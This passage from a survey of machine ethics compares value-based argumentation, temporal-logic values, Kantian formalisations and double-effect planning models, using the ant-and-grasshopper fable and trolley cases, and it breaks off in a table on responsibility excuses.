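As with single actions, the pluses and minuses give arguments for and against each plan, and the robot's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed. Arguments for different plans also attack each other. Here, the argument that the third plan promotes safety survives every attack, so the robot follows that plan and gets its feet wet. If the robot ranked its own condition first, no argument for any plan would survive.

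Plans can represent patterns that state-by-state choices cannot. Suppose an agent can work or rest at each of two fields, and that working promotes food and resting promotes pleasure. Working at one field and resting at the other promotes both values, while working twice or resting twice promotes only one. An agent that compared the sets of values each plan promotes would choose one of the two mixed plans.

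Luo and colleagues give each argument one value and avoid comparing sets of values, because they think there is no uncontroversial way to derive a ranking of sets from a ranking of values. If food ranks first, the argument that working twice produces food is therefore as strong as the argument that a mixed plan does, and their method does not exclude working twice.

A plan's values still come from labels on single steps. Giving the grasshopper food has the same label whether or not the ant promised to do so, so a plan that includes the promise gets no credit for keeping it.

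### Values as formulas over time

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) expresses a value as a condition on the whole course of events. It writes these conditions in a version of linear temporal logic for finite histories, whose formulas are built from facts about the state using "not", "and" and operators for time. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) had already used linear temporal logic to represent moral and social norms in Markov decision processes, where actions can have uncertain results. Grandi, Lorini and Parker assume that each joint action has a definite result.

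| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| do(i, a) | agent i performs action a now |
| X φ ("next") | there is a next moment, and φ is true then |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment from now until then |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later moment |
| G φ ("henceforth") | φ is true now and at every later moment |

(The paper's printed definition of G lacks a negation and would make G φ mean that φ is never true, but its examples use the meaning given here.)

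A promise can be written as a formula in this language. Suppose the ant has two ways of working in summer, one of which includes a promise to feed the grasshopper that winter if she is hungry. Call this action "promise". The value of keeping the promise is then:

G(do(ant, promise) → X(hungry → do(ant, give)))

The formula means that whenever the ant makes the promise, if the grasshopper is hungry at the next moment, the ant gives her food then. It is true or false of a whole history.

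| Summer | Winter | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| He promises, she plays | He gives her food | true |
| He promises, she plays | He refuses | false |
| He works without promising, she plays | He refuses | true |
| He promises, she works | Both feast | true |

The second and third histories contain the same step from q6 to q7, but only the second breaks a promise. If the ant ranks promise-keeping above his own pleasure, he feeds the grasshopper after a promise and feasts when there was none, using the same value order in both cases.

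A similar formula can express limited forgiveness. Let P mean that the grasshopper plays without a promise from the ant and the ant feeds her the next winter anyway. The formula G(P → ¬XF P) allows this at most once. For the two fields, the formula do(ant, work) ↔ X do(ant, rest), evaluated at the start of the summer, is true of the two mixed plans and false of the other two.

The promise formula has some odd consequences. The ant can satisfy it by never promising anything. If he breaks one promise, the formula is false whatever he does afterwards, so it gives him no reason to keep the next one. A separate formula for each year would correct this. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the related limitation that their approach is less suited to values people can satisfy by degrees.

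The 2023 paper ranks formulas in levels of importance and compares histories one level at a time. A history is better if, at the first level where the two differ, it satisfies every formula the other does and at least one more. If each history satisfies a formula at that level that the other does not, they are incomparable. Comparing the number of satisfied formulas at each level instead removes this incomparability.

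In the paper's example, a childcare robot called Rob shares toys between two children. The values, from most to least important, are that each child ends up with a toy, that nobody ever takes a toy from someone else, and that the children end up with equal numbers of toys. With two toys, Rob can satisfy all three by giving one to each child. With one toy, Rob should give it to one of the children. If equality ranked first and having a toy ranked third, Rob should keep it.

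An agent may have to choose a plan without knowing what others will do. In Grandi, Lorini and Parker's model, an optimistic agent compares the best outcomes of its plans and a pessimistic agent compares the worst. A pessimistic grasshopper who puts her life first will work all summer even if the ant has promised to feed her, because the worst outcome of playing is that he breaks his word. To benefit from the promise, she needs some reason to rule that outcome out.

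### What it costs to find the best plan

Most of the complexity results come from the 2022 paper, and the 2023 paper applies them to plans for several agents. Grandi and colleagues prove that an agent can compare two given plans in polynomial time. The agent works out the history each plan produces and checks every formula against it. It can also easily explain the result by pointing to the value or set of values that decided the comparison.

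Finding out whether a better plan exists is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. No polynomial-time method is known for such problems. Deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values is also PSPACE-complete.

Rob, for example, has 25 possible actions at each moment, including doing nothing, so he has 25¹⁰ plans of ten steps, or about 95 trillion. An agent could check them one at a time while storing only two, but this might take far too long. Ordinary planning with a single goal is also PSPACE-complete, so the difficulty does not come from the temporal formulas. Still, a robot may often have to act on a plan without a guarantee that it is the best available.

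A plan of this kind is also a fixed list of actions, so the ant cannot use it to wait and see whether the grasshopper is idle again. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) instead uses strategies, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. With a strategy, the ant can feed the grasshopper after a first idle summer and refuse after a second.

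Some values depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what happened. Suppose a lifeguard has promised to watch a beach but goes home to sleep. If nobody gets into trouble, he still satisfies the formula "whenever someone is drowning, the lifeguard rescues them". Skalse and Abate call tasks that depend on what is possible modal tasks, and point out that linear temporal logic describes only what occurs. Their third theorem is that a Markov reward can reproduce the ordering of policies for any such task in one known environment. But no single reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. A designer could list the places from which the lifeguard could reach a swimmer in time and require him to stay in one of them, but the list would have to change if he got a faster boat.

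## Consequentialism, duty and virtue on the same diagram

A designer who wants an agent to follow an established ethical theory has to decide how to build that theory into the diagram. Bench-Capon compares three families of theory, using the ant and the grasshopper as his test case:

- Consequentialism judges an act only by its consequences. Act utilitarianism considers the consequences of the individual act, while rule utilitarianism considers those of a general rule requiring such acts.
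- Deontology judges an act by whether it conforms to a set of rules, whatever its consequences. The rules might come from reason, as Kant thought, from a fair social contract or from divine command.
- Virtue ethics, which goes back to Plato, Aristotle and Confucius, judges an act by the virtues or vices it exemplifies. It recognises many kinds of moral reason and relies on practical wisdom to choose between them.

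### Three ways to build the agent

Like a chess program, a consequentialist agent needs an evaluation function, which scores states and the steps leading to them, and a search procedure, which follows the diagram forward and compares the results.

The agent also has to choose without knowing what others will do. Bench-Capon describes a solution by the logician John Horty that does not need probabilities. One action strongly dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever else happens, and better in at least one case. An action is right if no alternative strongly dominates it. In summer, playing is better for the grasshopper if the ant will work and feed her, and working is better if he will play, so both actions count as right.

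To build a deontological agent, the designer removes the forbidden transitions from the diagram. If an action is obligatory, the designer removes the alternatives. Electronic institutions, such as an early online market based on the Barcelona fish market, work this way. Any agent can join, but the system offers it only legal moves. For the ant and the grasshopper, Bench-Capon removes playing in summer and giving food in winter to an agent that played.

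The virtue agent uses the value-based arguments described earlier, with an order of values or needs that is free of vices such as selfishness. Bench-Capon also treats imprudence (taking excessive risks) and irresponsibility (ignoring long-term results) as vices. A just agent punishes vice, a tolerant one delays the punishment and a merciful one withholds it. He proposes this design himself because he knows of few, if any, agents based on virtue ethics.

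### Work or play, give or refuse

The table shows his verdicts on the two choices.

| Theory | Summer: work or play? | Winter: give or refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Work, because food is a more basic need than solitary play | Refuse, perhaps after tolerating an offence or two, because feeding idlers encourages idleness |
| Deontology | Work, because a ban on play is the simplest rule that prevents everyone from starving | Refuse, unless the player used a recognised exception, because unpunished breaches undermine the rule |
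| Virtue ethics | Work, because playing is irresponsible, imprudent or selfish | Refuse out of justice, or give once or twice out of tolerance; give if there was an agreement |

The three theories agree on almost everything, mostly because of how Bench-Capon sets them up. His consequentialist and virtue agents rely on the same hierarchy of needs, and he chooses the deontological rules by asking which states the community wants to avoid. He acknowledges that a rule-following agent may then behave just like a consequentialist one, with the designer having done the reasoning in advance. A deontologist who believed in a duty to feed the hungry, whatever they had done, would write the opposite rule for winter.

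The consequentialist verdicts also depend on assumptions that aren't in the diagram. For example, a designer might score a gain in pleasure as 1, a loss of pleasure as –1 and a death as –10, and add up both agents' scores for one year.

| Year | Summer | Winter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, both feast | –2 | +2 | 0 |
| Both play, both starve | +2 | –20 | –18 |
| Ant works, grasshopper plays, ant gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
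| Ant works, grasshopper plays, ant refuses | 0 | –9 | –9 |

With these scores, a year in which the ant works and feeds the grasshopper is as good as one in which both work, and in winter the ant should always give. If the designer also awarded 10 points for the gift's plus for the grasshopper's life, the highest-scoring year would be one in which somebody plays and needs rescuing.

Bench-Capon gets a different answer for winter by considering how feeding idlers would affect later years. This makes sense in a large community, where others can learn from the grasshopper's fate. The diagram has only two agents, so refusing kills the grasshopper and leaves nobody to learn from her death. The threat of refusal could still persuade the grasshopper to work, but only if she knows about it in summer.

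The deontological design has a related problem. If no agent can play, nobody reaches winter without food, so the rule against giving never applies. Bench-Capon describes that rule as a deterrent, but it can deter only agents that can still play, such as those somebody else built.

### Fit and excuses

Bench-Capon concludes that each design suits a different kind of problem. Removing transitions works well in small, closed systems, where the designer can foresee every situation. He compares this with noughts and crosses, where a few simple rules are enough to play well. Search suits larger problems that are still well defined, such as chess. He recommends argument over values for ill-defined problems, where the designer cannot foresee everything and the agent needs information from others.

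He imagines that the grasshopper has a gun and will shoot the ant for refusing to feed her. The designer did not foresee this, so a consequentialist ant refuses and dies. He has acted wrongly, though perhaps excusably. A deontological ant also dies, but he has acted rightly because he followed the rules. The virtue agent can take in arguments from outside his diagram, so the grasshopper can tell him that he will die if he refuses. He may then reasonably give her the food. If he thinks she is bluffing and refuses, he is foolish but not unethical.

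This advantage comes from communication and has little to do with virtue. A consequentialist ant that could add her warning to its diagram would also hand over the food. Listening to others has drawbacks, since they may lie or make threats, and the agent has to judge whom to believe.

The agents also differ in the excuses they can offer when things go wrong. A deontological agent can say that it obeyed the rules. Bench-Capon points out that people rarely accept this excuse from a tax avoider, or from a driver who hits a pedestrian rather than swerve onto the wrong side of the road. An agent with deleted transitions can't offer it at all, because it has no record of the rules.

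To explain a choice, a consequentialist agent can present its diagram, evaluation function and search method. In Bench-Capon's example, a chess agent can either draw by repeating moves or play on and lose if its opponent makes no mistakes. It takes the draw, although its team needed a win. It can say that it expected its opponent to play well, but a critic may reply that it put its own record before the team.

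A virtue agent could receive "the team needs a win" as an argument against the draw. If it still took the draw, its value order would show that it ranked its own record above the team's need for a win. Bench-Capon thinks people will find this kind of explanation easier to assess than a claim to have maximised expected utility. The explanation does make the agent's priorities easier to see, but only for considerations that somebody has put into the graph.

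### How far each agent is from its theory

The search agent is fairly close to consequentialism, but it calculates before every decision, using whatever scores its designer chose. Bentham, one of the theory's founders, offered utility as a standard for judging actions and did not expect people to calculate it each time they acted.

The agent with deleted transitions is much further from deontology. It does not represent the law or the possibility of breaking it, so it cannot obey the law for its own sake. Its diagram treats forbidden actions and physically impossible ones alike, and so loses the distinction between what agents can do and what they may do, which made the AATS useful for studying norms. Moor would call it an implicit ethical agent, like the cash machine. The agent also cannot break a rule for a good reason. Bench-Capon accepts that it cannot obey the law for its own sake, because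 his definition of a weakly ethical agent concerns only behaviour, but he thinks a truly ethical agent must be able to consider violating a norm.

The virtue agent may really be a consequentialist. Bench-Capon concedes that it is "somewhat like consequentialism", because it works out what its actions would lead to and compares the results. It uses arguments and a ranking instead of a numerical score, but his definition of consequentialism doesn't require numbers.

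The agent differs from a standard utilitarian agent in two ways. It may put its own needs above another agent's needs at the same level, which an impartial consequentialist would not allow. It also considers virtues that depend on past events, such as keeping promises, though a consequentialist could add these to the evaluation function, for example by counting a broken promise as a bad result. The agent therefore looks most like a consequentialist with several values and some partiality towards itself.

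### McDowell's argument against codes

Aristotelian philosophers have a deeper objection to treating virtue as a ranking. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody can write down what a virtuous person knows. One can set out his argument in five steps:

1. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and does it because the situation requires it. She must therefore be able to recognise such requirements. This ability is a kind of knowledge, similar to perception.
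2. Kindness is not a separate ability. Sparing one person's feelings may violate another person's rights, and a kind person can tell when the right matters more. Virtue is therefore a single sensitivity to whatever a situation requires.
3. No set of rules can capture this knowledge. However carefully somebody drafts a code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong, even to a person who has not changed her mind.
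4. A person can still be rational and consistent without following a rule that anyone could state.
5. When several concerns apply, a ranking fixed in advance cannot decide between them, because that ranking would be a code. Instead, the virtuous person sees one fact about the situation as the one that matters.

McDowell concludes that people know what to do "by being a certain kind of person" rather than by applying universal principles.

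The fifth step rules out a fixed value order, and McDowell also rules out a separate ranking for each type of situation. For example, an agent that ranks honesty above kindness will tell a patient the truth about her illness, but it will also tell a host that his dinner was dull. A designer can add a different ranking for dinner parties, but on McDowell's view some case will always need another exception.

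McDowell supports the fourth step with an example from Wittgenstein. Someone learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing he had written or said up to 1000 ruled this out. When we trust people to continue correctly, we rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell argues that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement can depend on it too and still be rational.

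This example answers an objection to the third step but does not prove the step itself. Adding 2 depends on a shared sense of sameness, yet it has a formula. McDowell's claim that morality has no such formula rests mainly on Aristotle's remark that ethical generalisations hold only for the most part, and on the expectation that readers will find a moral formula implausible.

McDowell also denies that virtuous people weigh reasons against each other. On his view, danger is normally a reason to run away, but when courage requires someone to face it, the situation silences that reason, and she has no reason to run. Someone who feels the pull of that reason and overcomes it is merely self-controlled. A value-based argumentation framework weighs reasons by the rank of their values. It may lead to the same act, but it does not capture the difference between a virtuous agent and a self-controlled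 one.

Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, gives two replies to the third step. He considers it a caricature to say that people who follow principles apply them mechanically. A principle may require someone to be helpful, but she still needs judgement and imagination to work out what would help. He also points out that moral principles can simply limit how people pursue their own aims, without describing a whole way of life. McDowell has not shown that it is impossible to state such limits in general terms.

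The first reply does not help a value-based agent, which applies its ranking mechanically. Only the designer exercises judgement, and only before the agent meets the situation. The second reply is more useful, because Bench-Capon requires an order to be free of vices, which excludes some orders without choosing a single correct one. McDowell could accept that a rule against selfishness is a good approximation, but he would expect it to have exceptions too.

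Other theories, such as W. D. Ross's, use general principles that other considerations can defeat. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, examines what uncodifiability means for ethics of this kind. Value-based argument resembles these theories in that each argument from a label is only presumptive, but the ranking that decides which attacks succeed has no exceptions.

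McDowell's argument matters less in a small, closed system. A designer who can list every state can also list the right action for each one, without needing a formula that covers situations outside the system. The argument matters most where new kinds of situation keep arising, and this is where Bench-Capon recommends the virtue agent. Other agents can use arguments to point out facts it has missed, but it will still weigh them by a value order its designer chose beforehand.

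Wallace thinks the best way to understand McDowell's alternative is to compare the virtuous person with a wine connoisseur, who can explain what is good about a particular wine without having a formula for good wine. The comparison makes sense only if the connoisseurs largely agree, but in modern societies thoughtful people often disagree about what virtue requires. If each community has its own connoisseurs, it is also unclear why their judgements should bind anyone else. Wallace does not consider these problems decisive, but a designer who wanted a machine to imitate virtuous people would have to choose whom it should imitate.

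### A logic for Kant's universal law

Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell's account of ordinary moral reasons against a possible Kantian objection that these reasons are incomplete without support from pure practical reason. Some machine ethics researchers have taken the Kantian side and tried to formalise a test that produces duties, so that the designer does not have to list them.

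*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic for Kant's Formula of the Universal Law, which allows people to act only on maxims that they can also will as universal laws. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Under Olson's practical interpretation, a maxim is impermissible if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

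In his main example, Karli wants money to travel. Her maxim is to promise Jan that she will repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. Olson writes it as:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The universal law replaces the named people with variables, so that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody:

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

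The proof assumes that somebody besides Karli wants travel money, that a promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Under the logic's rules for rational willing, an agent that wills something also wills whatever follows from it, and it cannot will both a claim and its negation. Anyone who acts on a maxim takes the action to be a cause of the maxim's purpose.

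The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Since somebody else wants travel money, it follows that somebody makes a false promise.
2. Nobody therefore believes promises to repay, so such promises do not get anyone money.
3. Karli therefore wills that her own promise will not get her the money.
4. She also wills her maxim, so she wills that her promise will get her the money.
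5. These contradict each other, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

The third assumption is too strong, because it means that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own false promise is enough, so the contradiction follows from her maxim alone and the proof does not need the universal law. Olson notes that real promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If trust failed only when most borrowers lied, the proof would need the universal law, as Kant intended. It would also have to assume that many people want travel money.

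Olson's treatment of the maxim of never helping others, so as to have time for leisure, does not have this problem. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But people need help to stay alive, and must be alive to will anything. Here the contradiction concerns something all willing requires, whereas in Karli's case it concerns her particular purpose. In Kant's terms, Karli has a perfect duty never to make such promises, while people have an imperfect duty to help others sometimes.

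The logic derives this second duty in an odd form. Olson defines an action as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Read strictly, his result obliges Karli to help somebody in order to have leisure time. Kant would hardly have accepted that reason for helping, and Olson wants agents to act for the right reasons.

The test gives the grasshopper a more flexible rule than Bench-Capon's ban. Her maxim is to play all summer for pleasure. If everyone who wanted pleasure did this, there would be no food and everyone would die, so she would be willing her own death. By Olson's classification, she has an imperfect duty to work in some summers, which leaves room for taking turns. But the logic doesn't represent time, and in the story she makes her choice in summer and dies only in winter. One could avoid relying on this omission by describing her purpose as enjoying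 the summer and surviving the winter. The contradiction would then concern her purpose, and she would have a perfect duty not to act on the maxim.

Olson accepts that the test depends on how somebody describes the maxim. If Karli planned to murder Jan, one could truthfully describe her plan as destroying a collection of cells, and the test might allow the plan under that description. His logic replaces a list of moral rules with general principles about willing and facts about the world, but someone still needs moral judgement to choose the description.

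### People as means and as ends

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires people to treat everyone as an end, never merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turn it into a test a computer can run. Their models list the available actions, the consequences, the goals of each action and the people it affects. Equations state which events cause which, and a mark shows whether an event affects a person positively or negatively.

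An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. The narrower one requires that something affecting the person helps bring about a goal. The broader one includes everyone affected by the action's consequences. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

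The test can forbid an action that makes everyone happier. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be pleased to see Alice happy. He uses Alice's happiness to please Celia, but her happiness is not one of his goals, so the gift is impermissible. It would be permissible if he also wanted Alice to be happy. An evaluation function that considered only the results would score both gifts the same.

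The test handles omissions less well. Lindner and Bentzen consider a man who could save a drowning woman but does nothing. Both definitions permit this, because he does not use her for anything. They therefore add a rule, inspired by Kant's wider duties, that the agent must choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Saving her benefits one person, while doing nothing has no goal, so he must save her.

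Their verdict under the broader definition depends on how the modeller writes the equation for drowning. In their equation, the woman drowns if there is an accident and the man does not rescue her. The test for whether doing nothing causes her death is to switch off "do nothing" without switching on "rescue". She still drowns, so his inaction does not count as a cause. If the equation instead had her drown when there is an accident and he does nothing, switching off "do nothing" would save her. His inaction would then count as a cause, and the broader definition would forbid it. The two equations agree in every situation that can arise, because he must always take exactly one of the two actions.

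The ant's choice in winter shows a further weakness. If he refuses in order to feast, his goal benefits only himself. If he gives in order to keep the grasshopper alive, his goal also benefits one person. If we write the equation for starvation in Lindner and Bentzen's way, both actions are permissible, and their extra rule ranks neither above the other because it counts how many people benefit but not how much. A feast therefore counts the same as a life. A value order that puts life above pleasure would favour giving.

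Olson objects that Lindner and Bentzen base moral judgement on an informal and subjective notion of how events affect people. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they cannot handle one of Kant's examples, in which a man enjoys an idle life instead of developing his talents. Both options benefit him, so their rules cannot explain why Kant thought idleness was wrong. Lindner and Bentzen decline to solve the problem by adding other people who would enjoy his art, because Kant saw the man's duty to develop his talents as one he owes to himself.

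## Intentions, ways of acting and reasons that change sign

The two Kantian tests depend on what an agent is trying to do and how it affects people in the process. Value labels record neither, because the function δ does not include the action. A transition between two given states therefore affects a value in the same way whichever joint action causes it, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) point out about their own model in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*.

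### Two actions with one set of labels

Suppose a patient is in severe pain and will die by evening without treatment. A doctor who wants to end the pain can give a lethal injection or withhold the treatment. If the model records only whether the patient is alive and whether he is in pain, the two actions start in the same state and end in the same state.

| Action | Result | Life | Relief from pain |
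|---|---|---|---|
| Inject | dead, no pain | – | + |
| Withhold treatment | dead, no pain | – | + |
| Treat | alive, in pain | = | = |

A doctor who ranks life first will treat the patient. A doctor who ranks relief first has equally good arguments for injecting and for withholding, and no other ranking of the two values favours one over the other. The model therefore cannot express the view, held by many people, that killing is worse than letting die, though others think the difference does not matter in itself.

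General clauses do not help, because they also compare only the facts in the two states. The designer can add the fact "the doctor has injected him", which splits the result into two states, each with its own labels. This works, but the state must then store what somebody did as well as how things are.

The same problem arises in two well-known thought experiments. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, she can save the five only by pushing a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man.

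Suppose a trolley is heading towards five people on the main track, and a man is standing on the side track. A bystander can either divert the trolley towards him or push him onto the main track, where his body will stop it. Either way, he dies and the five live, so a model that records only who is alive gives both actions the same labels.

### What double effect needs to know

The doctrine of double effect is a traditional explanation of why the two cases differ. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to that end. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, state the doctrine as five conditions. Checking each condition requires information that a plus or minus on a transition does not contain.

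| Condition | What the model must record |
|---|---|
| The action is good or neutral in itself | a value for the action |
| The agent intends something good | the agent's aims |
| The agent intends nothing bad | the agent's aims |
| Nothing bad is a means to the agent's aim | which events cause which |
| The good sufficiently outweighs the bad | amounts |

The argument scheme provides some of this, since every argument for an action includes a goal. If the bystander acts on the argument that pulling the lever will save the five, we can check whether her goal is good. But the diagram may support several arguments for the same action, and it does not show which one she acts on.

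Causal structure is harder to recover. A single step from "all alive" to "one dead, five alive" produces the death and the rescue together. Splitting the step into smaller ones shows the order of events, but not which events caused which. If the side track is short, the trolley will kill the man before it would have reached the five, but his death does not save them.

Comparing possible futures does not help either, because in both cases the man dies in every future in which the five survive. To find out whether his death is a means, one has to ask whether the five would still survive in a situation that is impossible in the model, where the bystander acts as before but the man does not die.

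### Labels on actions

The simplest repair is to attach values to actions instead of transitions, as *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) does with the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System. Each action gets a score of 1, 0 or –1 on each value, where 1 means that performing the action is "in the spirit of the value" and –1 means that it goes against the value. A value can be an intention, a duty or a virtue, as well as a consequence.

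The designer sorts the values into layers called strata. A higher stratum always takes priority over a lower one, and one version of the system adds the scores within a stratum. This solves the lifeboat problem. If the six lives share the top stratum, the trip to the sandbank scores 5 – 1 = 4 and the trip to the single swimmer scores 1 – 5 = –4, so the boat goes to the sandbank whatever happens to the hull.

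For the trolley, a designer could add the value "not using people". Pushing the man gets –1 on this value, while pulling the lever and doing nothing get 0. Where the new value belongs is then a moral question:

- In a stratum above life, it forbids pushing the man however many people would otherwise die.
- In the same stratum as life, it makes little difference. Pushing scores 4 – 1 = 3, doing nothing scores –4, and the agent pushes.
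- In the same stratum with a weight of 10, it forbids pushing to save five, since 4 – 10 = –6 is worse than –4. It allows pushing to save seven, since 6 – 10 = –4 is better than –6.

The last option matches the view that constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. But MARS only applies the label. A person has to work out beforehand whether an action uses someone, as pushing the man does and pulling the lever does not, and this is the question the doctrine of double effect is meant to answer.

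Attaching scores to actions also loses the transition system's ability to make the verdict depend on the starting state. Badea scores "take insulin" as good for Hal's life and bad for Carla's life and her property. Both lives are in the top stratum, so the effects on them cancel out, and Hal should leave the insulin because of Carla's property rights. The verdict is the same whether or not anyone can afford a replacement, because the example has no states to record who has money. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model, an impartial Hal should take the insulin in three of the four starting states.

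Bench-Capon and Atkinson's repair keeps the states and adds each joint action at a particular time as a point in the diagram, between the state before it and the state after it. They build on work by Reed and Norman, who formalised Charles Hamblin's theory of commands. A command can be to bring about a result, perform an action, or bring about a result by a particular action, so Hamblin gave states and actions equal status. A revised function, δ*, can assign a sign to the step from a state to an action as well as to the change from one state to the next.

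Their example is a man waiting on a platform with a novel and a student's draft thesis in his bag. Reading the novel promotes enjoyment and reading the thesis promotes duty, but both leave him on the platform. In the original model, the designer would need facts such as "he has read chapter 1" to distinguish the two activities. This adds many states and attaches the value to the wrong thing, because he enjoys the reading itself rather than having read a chapter. With δ*, each activity has its own label.

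The extra labels support new argument schemes. In the first, an action is worth doing because it promotes a value, whatever the action leads to. In two others, an agent may have to act now because otherwise a goal will not be realised, or because otherwise it will not be able to do something worthwhile later. For example, somebody may need to book a ticket today to go to the theatre tomorrow.

A designer could therefore mark injecting the patient as demoting respect for life and leave withholding unmarked. Unlike a score in MARS, the sign can depend on the state in which the doctor acts. But it doesn't depend on her aim, so injecting to end the pain gets the same label as injecting to inherit the patient's house.

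The schemes that look ahead do not detect whether a harm is a means to a goal either, because they test whether the action is necessary for the goal. Pulling the lever and pushing the man are both necessary for saving the five in their respective cases. The doctrine of double effect depends instead on whether the man's death is necessary for saving them.

### Testing whether a harm is a means

Lindner and colleagues answer that question with a planning model. It includes the agent's actions and separate events, such as the trolley moving forward, which happen at fixed times. A utility function gives a number to each action and each fact. An action's number need not match the numbers of the facts it brings about, so a designer can mark pushing as bad whatever its results.

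To test whether a fact is a means to a goal, the program deletes that fact from the effects of one or more actions and runs the plan again. If the goal then fails, the fact was a means. In the footbridge case, pushing has the effect "the man is dead on the track". Without that effect, he stays on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death was a means. In the lever case, the five survive even when the one man's death is deleted, because the trolley has turned.

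The program has to consider combinations of effects. Suppose a plan includes switching on a lamp and lighting a candle so that someone can see an object. The person can still see the object if the program deletes the light from one of these actions, but not if it deletes the light from both. With 20 effects, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

The table gives the verdicts of six principles and the difficulty of checking a plan against each.

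| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology: no action is bad in itself | allowed | forbidden | polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism: no reachable result is better | allowed | allowed | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm: omitting actions would not prevent any harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law: no alternative plan would prevent any harm | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
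| No harm as a means | allowed | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | allowed | forbidden | co-NP-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, but no polynomial-time method is known for finding that proof. Under double effect, the proof that a plan is impermissible can be the set of effects to delete. Utilitarianism is harder to check, on standard assumptions, because it again requires determining whether a better plan exists, while double effect requires examining only the plan and altered versions of it.

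*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) concludes more broadly that perfect moral machines are impossible, and it lists planning and causal inference among several sources of intractability. It also finds advantages in hybrids of moral theories. Double effect is one such hybrid because it combines a test of actions with a test of results. The intractability results concern the hardest cases, so they do not prevent a robot from checking a short plan.

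*Felix Lindner Publications* lists a 2020 journal article on the same subject and a robot called IMMANUEL that can explain its ethical decisions to people. The planning model is well suited to explanation because its conditions are separate. The program can report that pushing the man is impermissible both because pushing is bad and because his death is a means. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) extends this to explaining how plans compare under different principles.

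The verdicts depend on how the designer divides up the facts. "Dead on the track" combines being dead with being on the track, and only being on the track stops the trolley. Suppose instead that, in the model, pushing puts the man on the track and the trolley then kills him. Deleting his death would leave his body in the way and the five alive, so his death would no longer count as a means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The bystander can always say that she needed only his body on the track and would have been glad if he had survived. Unless the designer also marks being on the track as bad, only the first condition still forbids the push, because the designer gave pushing a negative value.

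The injection example also shows that counterfactual tests are unreliable when a second cause would produce the same outcome. To check whether the injection causes harm, the program removes it from the plan. The untreated patient still dies by evening, so by this test the injection does no harm. The test for means fails in the same way, because if the injection did not kill him, his illness would, and his pain would still end.

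The fifth condition is looser than the doctrine it represents. Lindner and colleagues require the final state to have positive total utility, and that total includes good facts that the plan did not cause. Suppose a plan saves one person and kills two as a side effect, while ten other people in the model are safe throughout. If each life counts for 1 and each death for –1, the total is 1 – 2 + 10 = 9, and the plan meets the condition. Comparing the final state with what would have happened without the plan would correct this.

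### Responsibility when an agent has several values

Parker and colleagues (2024) instead leave intentions aside and focus on what the agent could have prevented. They define passive responsibility as allowing something to happen. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it occurs and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. The doctor is passively responsible for the patient's death whether she injects him or withholds treatment, because treating him would have kept him alive. Similarly, the bystander is responsible for one death and five rescues whether she uses the lever or pushes.

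The definition is more useful when several values are involved at once. Suppose a cleaning robot has time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and does neither. It could have prevented either failure, so a definition that considered each value separately would hold it responsible for both. Parker and colleagues compare whole histories instead. Under their definition, the robot is responsible for the dry plants or the full bins, depending on which alternative is considered, but never for both together.

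They also allow excuses. An agent accused of choosing the wrong strategy has a weak excuse if its own strategy would have turned out better for some possible behaviour of the other agents. This standard is very lenient. A grasshopper who plays all summer and starves can reply that playing would have been better if the ant had fed her, however unlikely that was.

An agent has a strong excuse only if its strategy could have beaten the alternative by at least as much as it lost. Parker and colleagues show why this standard fails. The table shows how many jobs the robot completes, depending on what a customer in the building does.

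| Robot's strategy | Customer's first option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

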